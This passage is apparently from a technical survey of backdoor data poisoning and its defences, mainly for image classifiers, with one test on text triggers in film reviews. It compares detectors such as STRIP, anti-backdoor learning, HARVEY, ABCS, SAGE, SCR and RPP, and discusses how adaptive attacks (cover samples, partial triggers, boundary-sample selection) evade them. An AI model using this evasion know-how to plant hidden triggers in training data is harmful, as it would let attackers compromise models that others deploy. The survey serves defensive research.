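classification loss + λ·‖*h*(*G*(*x*)) − μ‖²,

where λ sets how much concealment matters. Real attacks use various measures of distance, but they all add a term of this kind.

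Both *h* and μ depend on the network's weights, which the victim sets in ordinary data poisoning. The attacker supplies only images and labels, and the victim's loss rewards correct labels but not closeness in latent space. The attacker can design images that lie close to the target class in a surrogate network's latent space, but they may lie elsewhere in the victim's.

In an experiment in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker trained a network with an added objective meant to make the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images resemble those of clean ones. The attack succeeded 80.8% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 75.6%. When the defender trained with the paper's method instead, the success rate fell to 1.9% and clean accuracy rose to 90.0%. The paper's explanation is that concealment enforced by a special loss doesn't transfer well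 to a model trained without that loss. A victim who received the attacker's network might also notice its low clean accuracy.

### Combining concealment with sample selection

He and colleagues combined boundary selection with both adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the success rate with random images, then with boundary samples:

| Defence | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
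| None | 76.5% → 73.6% | 97.5% → 95.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 62.0% → 70.1% | 93.1% → 93.7% |
| STRIP | 0.7% → 8.6% | 21.3% → 29.8% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 4.5% → 6.9% | 5.2% → 8.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 72.4% → 74.2% | 2.2% → 14.3% |

Boundary selection helped at least a little under every defence. Both adaptive attacks did badly against anti-backdoor learning, which doesn't depend on where samples lie in latent space.

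He and colleagues' random-selection figures without a defence and after spectral signatures match Qi and colleagues' results to the decimal for both attacks. But Qi and colleagues used a different network and 150 payload samples, while He and colleagues describe a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 images. If these baselines come from the earlier paper, they aren't directly comparable with the boundary-selection results.

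Boundary selection also worked well with the three attacks in which the attacker controls training. On CIFAR-10, it raised their success rates after STRIP from 80–82% to 87–88%. Other aims conflict. For example, a clean-label attacker who picks images that hide the trigger from people loses some attack strength.

Spread labels and boundary selection would probably interfere with each other too, though nobody seems to have tested the combination. If the network already gives a boundary sample a confidence of 0.50 for the target class, and its spread label assigns that class only 0.40, training on the sample would lower the target's score, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Training on a typical image with a target confidence of 0.01 would still raise the score.

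### Newer detectors against the adaptive attacks

Detectors from 2025 and 2026 do much better against cover samples, at least in their developers' own tests. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through the network's layers. At each layer, it ranks the other samples by closeness to the input and records the rank of the first one from the input's predicted class. A truck image with a trigger for "airplane" tends to be near other trucks in the early layers and near airplanes only in later ones. The method compares the input's ranks across layers with those of clean airplane images, giving more weight to the layers that separate the classes best. It needs 200 clean images per class.

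Mo and colleagues tested cover samples and partial triggers separately and together on CIFAR-10. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of flagged inputs that are triggered. TED is the earlier version of their method.

| Attack | Success rate, no defence | STRIP | SCAn | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 99.8% | 97.3% | 86.5% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
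| With cover samples | 100% | 7.9% | 64.8% | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| With partial triggers | 100% | 3.0% | 58.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With both | 69.7% | 10.4% | 64.8% | 92.2% | 97.8% |

Either technique alone defeated STRIP, while using both weakened the attack by about 30 percentage points. The partial-trigger tests also used an overlay on the whole image instead of a small square, so the rows differ in trigger pattern as well as technique.

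TED-LaST scored 93.7% against Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend attack and 92.9% against their Adaptive-Patch attack, while STRIP scored 8.2% and 1.9%. STRIP's low score against Adaptive-Blend is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' results, in which STRIP cut that attack's success rate to 0.7%.

Mo and colleagues tested equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, which inflates the scores. Their figures for Adaptive-Blend imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one input in 300 carried the trigger, fewer than one in 20 flagged inputs would be triggered. TED-LaST checks inputs at test time, when the trigger is at full strength, so these results don't show how well it would find the weaker triggers in a training set.

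*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) separates the features a class normally has from those the trigger adds. It reports strong results against Adaptive-Blend and a variant whose trigger contains content from the target class to make this separation harder.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) checks training labels with CLIP, a model trained separately to match images with text. Cover samples can't change CLIP's latent representations, because CLIP doesn't train on the poisoned set. To test the defence, the researchers took a faint wave pattern, halved its opacity and added a random half of its 16 pieces to each poisoned training image. The defence missed many poisoned samples, mostly ones with weak triggers, but caught most of those with strong triggers.

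## Finding poisoned samples by how they are learned and how they react to changes

The detectors described so far compare where samples lie in latent space. Others track each sample's loss during training, because networks often learn poisoned samples sooner than clean ones. A third group alters the image or the network and checks whether the prediction changes, because a trigger can keep the prediction the same even when the rest of the image no longer supports it.

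### Isolating what the network learns first

Loss usually falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, because learning the trigger lowers the loss on all poisoned samples at once, while clean samples vary much more.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Lyu and colleagues used this difference to train a clean model directly on suspect data, without knowing how much of it was poisoned. The usual settings are:

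1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, using a modified loss.
2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on the other 99%.
4. Unlearn the isolated samples, by changing the weights for five epochs to raise the loss on them.

If ℓ is the ordinary loss, the modified loss is

sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ,

with γ often set to 0.5. When a sample's loss drops below 0.5, which happens at a confidence above *e*^−0.5, or 0.61, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This should hold clean samples near 0.5 while poisoned ones, which the network learns very fast, fall through. The best γ differs between attacks. As Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a small value may not suppress the backdoor, and a large one can harm accuracy on clean images.

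Unlearning can work even if the isolated set contains only some of the poisoned images. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, at least 4,500 of them stay in the data for step 3, but breaking the link between trigger and label on 500 images should weaken it on the rest.

When few images are poisoned, the defense also makes the network unlearn many clean ones. One percent of 50,000 images is 500, so if the attacker poisoned only 100, at least 400 of the isolated images are clean, even with a perfect ranking. If nobody has poisoned the data, all 500 are clean. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), Zhao and Wressnegger ran anti-backdoor learning on unpoisoned data, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 37.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

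### When poisoned samples aren't learned faster

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tracked the loss on poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images under several attacks. In most cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images, and faster still when the poisoning rate was higher or the trigger was stronger. The network also rarely forgot a poisoned image once it had learned it.

BadNets was an exception because the loss on its patched training images was no lower than on clean ones, although the attack worked well at test time without a defence. Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping during training sometimes removed the small patch, leaving, for example, a cat labelled "airplane" with no trigger to explain the label. Li, Lyu and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found higher accuracy on clean samples early in training, but note that it covered only simple BadNets attacks.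 Yet anti-backdoor learning cut the success rate of BadNets to 0.4% in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, so the exception evidently depends on the set-up.

Whether the method works can depend on how much of the data is poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack that distorts each image to make its content harder to recognise. The 500 images it isolated were all clean at a poisoning rate of 5%, but all poisoned at 10%, which on CIFAR-10 means every image in the target class.

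Zhao and Wressnegger got a very different result with the same attack. They also poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the dataset, and anti-backdoor learning reduced the attack's success rate to 1.5%. The two groups used slightly different networks and may have distorted the images differently, but neither tested what caused the disagreement.

Poisoned samples can also have a higher loss than clean ones. A defence called DBD first trains most of the network for 1,000 epochs without labels, so nothing in this training links the trigger to the target class. It then fits the last layer for 10 epochs. A truck with the trigger should still have features similar to those of other trucks, so the label "airplane" gives it a high loss. DBD treats the half of the data with the highest loss as suspect.

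Zhao and Wressnegger measured what share of the poisoned images fell in the high-loss half. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was between 42% and 86%, depending on the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, it was at most 4.1%, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The poisoned images evidently had lower losses than the clean ones, so DBD kept almost all of them.

### Overlaying other images

STRIP, introduced in 2019, tests whether a prediction survives when other images cover the input. The defender overlays the suspect image with *N* clean images, one at a time, and runs each mixture through the trained network. If *p*ₙₖ is the confidence in class *k* for mixture *n*, the score is the average entropy in bits:

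*H* = −(1/*N*)·Σₙ Σₖ *p*ₙₖ·log₂ *p*ₙₖ.

If the network assigns every mixture to the target class with certainty, *H* is 0 bits. If it spreads its confidence evenly over ten classes each time, *H* is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If it gives the target class a probability of 0.97 each time and splits the rest equally among the other nine, *H* is 0.29 bits. The defender flags images whose entropy is unusually low compared with known clean images.

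*H* would also be 0 if the network confidently assigned every mixture to a different class, because the formula averages the entropy of each prediction. STRIP relies on networks usually making low-confidence predictions when two ordinary photographs are overlaid.

*BackdoorBench* includes one version of STRIP that checks inputs at test time and another that searches a training set. Both need some clean images. STRIP assumes that the trigger remains visible under the overlay, works on almost any image and produces a confident prediction. A faint trigger may not remain visible, since blending two images equally reduces a pattern at 10% opacity to 5%. Some triggers work on only one source class, and cover samples or spread labels can make the prediction less confident.

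### Scaling pixels or weights

SCALE-UP, a detector from 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors, caps them at the maximum brightness, and counts how many of the brighter copies keep the original label. A clean photograph soon washes out, but a black-and-white patch doesn't change, because black stays at 0 and white is already at 255.

The method assumes that the trigger still works after this treatment, which is less certain for a faint overlay. Suppose an overlay raises one pixel from 100 to 110 and another from 20 to 24. Tripling the brightness pushes the first pixel past the maximum of 255 with or without the overlay, so both values are capped at 255 and the difference disappears. The second pixel becomes 60 without the overlay and 72 with it, so the difference triples. Whether the trigger survives therefore depends on how bright the underlying image is.

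IBD-PSC, the detector that Nguyen and colleagues tested on clean-label attacks, scales the network's weights instead. Multiplying all the raw outputs by the same number wouldn't change which class has the highest score, so the detector scales up the parameters of normalisation layers. It then averages the confidence in the original label over several altered networks and flags inputs whose confidence stays high. The method doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it relies on the trigger raising the target class's score more than ordinary content raises any class's score.

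By contrast, a related defence, D-ST, looks for samples that are unusually sensitive to image transformations. The two approaches can be compatible because STRIP's overlays leave a patch where it is, whereas a crop or rotation may move or remove it. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, D-ST found almost all BadNets images with ResNet-18 but only 7% with a smaller network. With ResNet-18, it found 24% of the WaNet images.

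### Strengthening the backdoor to find its samples

HARVEY strengthens the backdoor instead of suppressing it. Zhao and Wressnegger presented the method in February 2025, and a preprint followed in July 2026. They train a network to learn the backdoor well and little else, then use that network to find the poisoned samples. They argue that this is easier than training a clean reference network, because networks usually learn a backdoor more easily than the normal task.

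HARVEY measures how well a sample fits its label by the reverse cross-entropy,

*C*·(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the confidence in the given label and *C* is a constant. It treats samples with a loss below *C*/2 as suspect, which simply means that *p* is above 0.5. The full procedure is:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Take the half of the samples with the lowest loss as the first suspect set.
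2. Train a new network on the suspect set for 10 epochs. Then spend one epoch raising its loss on the remaining samples that it classifies correctly.
3. Score the whole dataset with this network and split it at *p* = 0.5. Use the lowest-loss half of the suspect side in the next round, adding samples where needed so that no class disappears.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same network for 20 rounds in all.
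5. By the last round, the network also marks most clean images of the target class as suspect. Use the version from the first round to recheck the suspects, and return those with a high loss to the clean set.
6. Train the final network from scratch on the clean set.

Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of the result to their choice of loss. Replacing it with the usual loss, −ln *p*, lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 to 9.5 percentage points. But both losses fall as *p* rises, so they rank samples in the same order, and the difference comes from the cut-off. Zhao and Wressnegger set the cut-off for the usual loss at 5.0, which corresponds to a confidence of *e*^−5, or 0.7%, so the filter discarded any image whose label had at least that much confidence. A cut-off of 0.69 would have given the same split as HARVEY's.

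HARVEY was tested against six attacks, five at a poisoning rate of 10% and a clean-label one that altered half of the target class. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it caught 98.5% to 100% of the poisoned images. Between 56% and 75% of the flagged images were poisoned, which implies a false positive rate of about 3% to 9%. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and clean accuracy was within about a percentage point of an undefended network's. The whole defence took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

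An attacker who knows about HARVEY could try to mislead it by adding clean samples that are as easy to learn as the poisoned ones. Zhao and Wressnegger simulated this by filling part of the dataset with copies of a single airplane picture. Even so, the attacks succeeded at most 2.6% of the time after the defence, although clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

They also report that HARVEY worked at poisoning rates below 10%. It failed most seriously with different triggers, when they retested it for their next method.

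### Keeping only uncertain samples

A defender only needs to identify enough clean samples to train a good network. Anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS), which Zhao and Wressnegger presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for a coreset, a subset that trains a network about as well as the whole dataset. Networks learn little more from samples they already classify with high certainty. Since these include most of the poisoned samples, discarding them should remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

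The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the network's prediction, *H*ₜ(*x*), after each training epoch *t*. It rescales the entropies within each epoch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then averages over *T* epochs:

CENT(*x*) = (1/*T*)·Σₜ (*H*ₜ(*x*) − minₜ)/(maxₜ − minₜ).

Suppose a clean image has rescaled entropies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 in three epochs, and a poisoned one has 0.5, 0.1 and 0. They differ by only 0.1 in the last epoch, but their averages are 0.53 and 0.20. Late in training, the network's predictions are confident for almost every image, so a ranking based on one late epoch can let in many poisoned images by chance.

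Entropy also differs from loss in that it is computed without the label. If the network confidently classifies a cat image with the trigger and the label "airplane" as a cat, the loss is high but the entropy is low. The image can therefore have low entropy even before the network has learned the trigger.

ABCS works in three phases:

1. Train on everything for 10 epochs. Average the rescaled entropy over the correctly classified samples, and count how many samples lie above that average. This count sets the size of the coreset.
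2. Train for 40 more epochs. After each one, take the samples with above-average entropy and train on softened versions of their labels, which keeps the network unsure about them. Then update every sample's score.
3. Train a new network on the samples with the highest scores.

With ten classes, the softened label gives the original class a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. In the first two phases, the method does not randomly crop the images or change them randomly in other ways, which avoids the problem that Wu and colleagues suspected with BadNets.

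Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABCS with earlier defences on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows the mean attack success rate after each defence over five runs, with the standard deviation where it exceeds 5 points. Without a defence, all eight attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Attack | Anti-backdoor learning | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
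| Blend | 35.0% (± 38.2) | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Label-consistent | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware (a different pattern on each image) | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 60.0% (± 48.8) | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| ISSBA | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Low-frequency (a smooth pattern without fine detail) | 41.4% (± 51.2) | 39.6% (± 51.0) | 3.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 62.4% (± 9.7) | 75.4% | 5.7% |

HARVEY's result against the low-frequency attack is consistent with two almost complete failures and three successes. It failed consistently against Adaptive-Blend. On German traffic signs, both attacks still succeeded more than 96% of the time after HARVEY was applied. The first HARVEY paper did not include either attack in its tests.

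ABCS kept between 54% and 58% of the images as its coreset. For four of the eight attacks, the coreset contained no poison. For Adaptive-Blend, it contained about 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images, which made up 0.54% of the coreset. ABCS therefore excluded about 94% of the poison, but it also discarded about 40% of the clean images, which would be a very poor false positive rate for a detector. Clean accuracy still averaged 94.4% over the eight attacks, the same as without a defence, because most of the discarded images were easy ones.

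All these tests used many poisoned images. Adaptive-Blend had 2,500, although Qi and colleagues found that its poisoned images were already much less well hidden in latent space with 1,000. When Zhao and Wressnegger lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, or 500 images, the network learned the backdoor more slowly and the early difference in loss shrank. A few more poisoned images could end up in the coreset, but the attack's success rate after ABCS stayed below 5%. An attack with 100 poisoned images would use a fifth as many as this 1% test.

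The method also works on text, though by a smaller margin. On film reviews, models trained with ABCS still classified 4.9% of inputs with a rare trigger word as the target class, and 12.7% of inputs with a trigger based on sentence structure. With SEEP, an earlier defence made for text, the figures were 7.4% and 10.0%. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that ABCS has no theoretical guarantee and that its defence against Adaptive-Blend needs improvement.

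### Why difficult samples might escape

Attackers and defenders sometimes use the same scores. Before settling on entropy, Zhao and Wressnegger tried selecting clean samples by forgetting events and by the distance ‖*p* − *t*‖ between a prediction and its label, averaged over several epochs. Attackers can use both scores to choose which images to poison, so they may pick images that such a filter would keep as clean.

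This inference holds only if the images keep their high scores when the victim trains on them. The lower forgetting counts for Zhu and colleagues' learned mask suggest that the images may not.

Boundary samples could cause a similar problem for ABCS. Before a network has learned the trigger, it might give a triggered cat image near the boundary the probabilities 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02, which have an entropy of 1.12 bits. A typical cat image with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.16 bits. The boundary sample therefore looks more like the uncertain images that ABCS is designed to keep, at least until the network learns the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ABCS against four adaptive attacks that make poisoned samples more uncertain or harder to learn.

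In the earlier two-class model, where *m* is the true class's lead and *w* is the trigger's effect, boundary samples could help an attacker evade STRIP. Reaching a confidence of 0.99 in the target class requires *w* = 4.6 for a boundary sample with *m* = 0, but *w* = 9.2 for a typical sample with *m* = 4.6. If STRIP then mixes in content that favours another class by 4.6, the weaker trigger only ties with that content, giving an entropy of 1 bit. The stronger trigger still gives a confidence of 0.99, and the low entropy of 0.08 bits reveals the attack.

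The same model doesn't explain why boundary samples would escape a search for low loss. At *w* = 2.3, the boundary sample has a loss of 0.10 and the typical one a loss of 2.4, so anti-backdoor learning should isolate the boundary sample first. But boundary samples increase *w* less, so the network may learn the trigger more slowly. We can't tell from this model which effect is larger in a real network.

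In a clean-label attack, a difficult image's higher initial loss should help it avoid isolation, but the network also learns the trigger faster from such images, which lowers their loss. These opposing effects might explain why the two earlier tests of anti-backdoor learning against clean-label attacks gave conflicting results.

Direct evidence that choosing which samples to poison weakens these defences comes from He and colleagues, who measured attack success after STRIP and anti-backdoor learning, and from Nguyen and colleagues, who measured detection by IBD-PSC. *BackdoorBench* compares random selection with selection by low confidence, high entropy or a small margin between the top two classes, but it measures only attack success without a defence. Random selection and small margins usually did best.

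Some defenders try to rely less on sharply separating poisoned samples from clean ones by their loss. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that triggers can be too entangled with ordinary features for a strict separation, and that a defence doesn't always need one. In *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense*, Shen and colleagues (2025) combine loss statistics with the meaning of the images, so a poisoned sample with an unremarkable loss might still stand out because its content doesn't fit its label. Checking the content would help less against clean-label attacks, where the images do fit their labels.

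## Detection with trusted data, and what can be guaranteed

Most detectors have to infer what clean data looks like from a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. A defender with a small set of verified clean samples can measure this directly, as STRIP and SCAn do.

It is hard to make sure that the trusted samples are clean. Han and colleagues cite a test from the Meta-Sift study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle alterations and correct labels. The same study found that a detector with 100 trusted images did worse than a random baseline once one of them was poisoned. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 images drawn at random have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Inspectors who miss 86% of poisoned images would lower that chance only to about 58%.

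### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues, who also designed Adaptive-Blend, introduced confusion training in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). It uses the trusted images to stop the network from learning the normal task:

1. Give the trusted images wrong labels, and keep changing those labels during training.
2. Train a network on batches of these images and batches of suspect data, with far more weight on the mislabelled ones.
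3. Flag the suspect samples whose labels the network still predicts correctly.

Suppose the mislabelled batches count 19 times as much as the suspect data, and their wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. For an ordinary airplane, the loss is lowest when the network gives "airplane" a probability of 1/20, or 0.05, and each other class about 0.106, so the network misclassifies it. No trusted image contains the trigger, so the mislabelled batches don't contradict the link between trigger and label, and the network can still fit a triggered cat labelled "airplane".

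Yang and colleagues tested confusion training with 30 trusted images per class. It found at least 77% of the poisoned images in 24 of 30 tests and none in the other six. Its average false positive rate was under 3% on each dataset. One of the failures was against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, but it found 98.6% of the poisoned images from the same attack on CIFAR-100, so cover samples alone can't explain the failure.

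*ASSET* (2023) gives one reason for failures against clean-label attacks. Some optimised triggers are so entangled with the target class's ordinary features that disrupting those features also disrupts the trigger. ASSET instead trains with opposite objectives on the trusted and suspect sets. In *RPP* (2026), Lin, Yu and colleagues tested both methods against the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10. Confusion training found 22% of the poisoned images and ASSET found 92%. However, Han and colleagues report that confusion training cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91.2% to 9.9%. Removing about a fifth of the poisoned images would be unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the two set-ups must differ in a way that neither paper explains.

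### SAGE compares samples with known poison

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, also uses verified poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, its default verified set has two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones, just 22 in total.

So few images would be useless for training a network, so SAGE trains its feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. It learns to place images with the same label close together. The extractor then turns every suspect image into a vector of 256 numbers and compares it with the 22 verified images. If *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, the estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned is

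Σⱼ exp(τ·simᵢⱼ)·*g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·simᵢⱼ),

where simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ sets how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

SAGE removes an image that is equally similar to all 20 clean examples only if the image is more similar to the two poisoned ones by ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues list τ as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same extractor, so the required difference is 0.18 or 0.65, respectively.

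They tested four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images. Three of these use the Wicked Oddities method of choosing difficult images. The table gives attack success rates after filtering and retraining:

| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Difficult images, patch | 89.7% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 27.2% |
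| Difficult images, Blend | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 46.2% |
| Difficult images, SIG | 93.7% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

SAGE did best of the three against difficult images, but between a quarter and a half of triggered images still got the target label. FLARE reduced every attack's success rate to about 10% or less but lowered clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept clean accuracy at 93% or more.

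SAGE was also given information the other methods lacked, because two known poisoned images reveal the target class in a clean-label attack. Finding those two images could take a lot of work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an inspector who recognized every poisoned image would have to look at about 200 random images to find two, and one who missed 86% of the poisoned images would have to look at about 1,430.

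Han and colleagues also tested SAGE against three attacks that use no trigger and are designed to make the model misclassify one particular test image. SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 test while removing fewer than 1,000 images in all. In its one test on Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250.

SAGE assumes that the known poisoned images resemble the rest of the poison. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, or use a second trigger that isn't among the verified examples. Han and colleagues mention the first possibility but didn't test any attack designed to evade SAGE.

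### SCR examines what clean references can't explain

SCR, the detector Yang and colleagues propose, needs only clean examples, but more of them. The default of 30 per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of its training set.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute latent vectors for all suspect and trusted images.
2. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of trusted vectors with the same label that comes closest to its own vector. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1.
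3. Subtract this average. The remainder is called the residual.
4. Within each label, look for a group of residuals shifted in a common direction, and measure the size of the shift.
5. Select labels whose shift is unusually large compared with the others.
6. In those labels, flag images whose residuals extend further in the common direction than the trusted images' own residuals normally do.

Suppose a class has three trusted vectors, (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). A clean image at (1, 1, 0) is a weighted average of them, so its residual is zero. Two poisoned images at (1, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 2) have different content but the same residual, (0, 0, 2), which is the part the trigger added. SCR thus removes much of the natural variation that can hide poison from spectral signatures.

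Averaged over the attacks on each dataset, SCR found 99.7% to 99.9% of the poisoned images, and never less than 98.2%. After filtering and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%. Removing the same number of random images from each class left that rate between 60% and 94%. Detection got worse with very few trusted images and improved little beyond about 30 per class.

None of the twelve attacks uses boundary selection, and poisoned images made up at least about 9% of the images with the target label in every test, compared with about 2% in He and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests. A boundary sample would probably have a smaller residual than a typical one, because the target class's trusted images can explain more of its content. The trigger's contribution to the residual would remain, but SCR might not detect a shift shared by so few images.

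SCR also assumes a single target class. An attacker who targeted many classes could make a large shift look normal, as with SCAn.

### Rare images can look like poison

A clean image can be as hard to reconstruct as a poisoned one. In the three-vector example, an unusual airplane at (6, 0, 0) lies outside the trusted images, and the closest average is (4, 0, 0). Its residual is (2, 0, 0), the same length as the residual of a poisoned image. One such image wouldn't matter much, because SCR looks for shared directions. But if seaplanes make up 2% of the airplane class, CIFAR-10 contains 100 of them, and their residuals could well point the same way. A random sample of 30 trusted airplanes would include no seaplanes 55% of the time.

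SCR's comparison between classes gives some protection against false positives. With it, SCR flagged nothing on the three unpoisoned datasets. When Yang and colleagues removed the comparison and filtered every class, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%, so natural variation often looks like poison by this measure.

Once SCR selects a class, it can discard many of the clean images in it. The average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.96%, or roughly 950 clean images. If they all came from the target class, SCR discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images. On the same assumption, it discarded about 210 of the target class's 500 clean images on CIFAR-100. Against the source-specific attack on Tiny ImageNet, SCR wrongly flagged about 560 clean images. The target class has only 500, so SCR must have selected at least one other class too.

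After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images, but was close to or above that of a network trained on the original clean data.

Coverage matters even more for SAGE. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 images, up from about 200. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equally sized classes miss 1.2 classes on average, and images from a missing class have no similar clean example. The figure of 200 is doubtful, because the paper's main results for the same attacks imply about 350 to 510. Both tests concern coverage of whole classes, so neither paper shows which kinds of image within a class the detector wrongly removes.

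### What RPP guarantees about false alarms

RPP (randomized probability perturbation) adds random noise to each image and checks how much the prediction changes. Its score is

ΔP(*x*) = average over ε of maxₖ |*p*ₖ(*x*) − *p*ₖ(*x* + ε)|,

where ε is bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. In practice, Lin and colleagues average over three noisy copies. They expect a trigger to keep working under noise, so a low score is suspicious.

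The defender sets the threshold by scoring *n* trusted clean images and choosing a target false-alarm rate α. With *n* = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and RPP flags every suspect image at or below it.

The first guarantee concerns clean images. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the 100 trusted ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, the false positive rate is at most

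α + 1/(*n* + 1).

This is an average over possible trusted sets. Across trusted sets of 100, the rate typically varies by about 2.3 percentage points. The guarantee requires no assumption about the trigger, but it does not cover how much poison RPP finds.

The measured rates were much higher, reaching 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on a 50-class subset of Tiny ImageNet. These are averages over several runs, so an unlucky trusted set can't explain them. The trusted and suspect images probably aren't comparable in the way the proof requires. The network trained on the suspect images, which could make its predictions on them steadier, but apparently not on the trusted ones. The mix of classes also matters. In tests with the BadNets attack where the trusted set had the same uneven class sizes as the training data, the rate was between 0.5% and 13.7%.

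The average false positive rate can stay within the guarantee even when RPP performs badly on a rare class. If a class makes up 5% of the clean data and RPP flags every image in it and nothing else, the false positive rate is 5%, which the guarantee allows.

### What RPP certifies about poison

The second guarantee is the one Lin and colleagues call a certificate. Let δ be the change the trigger makes to an image's pixels, and ‖δ‖ its length. The theorem states that RPP is guaranteed to detect the poisoned image if

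‖δ‖ ≥ σ·(Φ⁻¹(*p* − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)),

where

- *p* is the probability that the network assigns the triggered image to the target class,
- *q* is an upper limit on the probability that it assigns the image without the trigger, but with noise, to the target class,
- ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score, for which Lin and colleagues substitute the detector's threshold,
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve.

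The theorem also assumes that noise always lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image. Lin and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, and it held for at least 99.6% of triggered images.

The published proof appears to establish the converse, namely that if a poisoned image's score is at most ζ, its trigger must be at least the stated length. This implies that shorter triggers get scores above ζ, but not that longer ones get low scores.

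A fragile trigger can meet all the conditions and still escape detection. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.99, and both ζ and *q* at 0.05, the required length is 1.55 + 1.64, or about 3.2. Suppose the trigger has length 3.5 but stops working completely under any noise. The image's score is then at least 0.99, above the detector's threshold of 0.05, so the detector misses it.

A defender can't compute the certificate, because the procedure needs the trigger as an input. The results reported as certification performance are measured detection rates, ranging from 84.5% to 100% of poisoned images on four datasets. These rates describe only the attacks, networks and settings tested, whereas a detection guarantee would cover every attack that meets its conditions, including untested ones.

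### Uneven class sizes

RPP's stronger claim is its performance when some classes are much larger than others. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. A network trained on such data already favours the large class, which makes the backdoor easier to plant. These are the true and false positive rates against BadNets:

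| Largest class ÷ smallest | Confusion training | IBD-PSC | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% / 8.7% | 99.4% / 4.5% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.0% / 14.0% | 85.4% / 12.0% | 100.0% / 9.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% / 3.2% | 51.7% / 17.8% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

Confusion training fails because the network predicts the large class for nearly everything, so it also fits that class's clean images. RPP scores each image separately and adjusts its threshold to the network's bias. On one dataset, the threshold was about 0.5 with equal classes and 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. This helps, but RPP's true positive rate against Adaptive-Blend still fell from 89.0% with equal classes to 41.5% at a ratio of 200.

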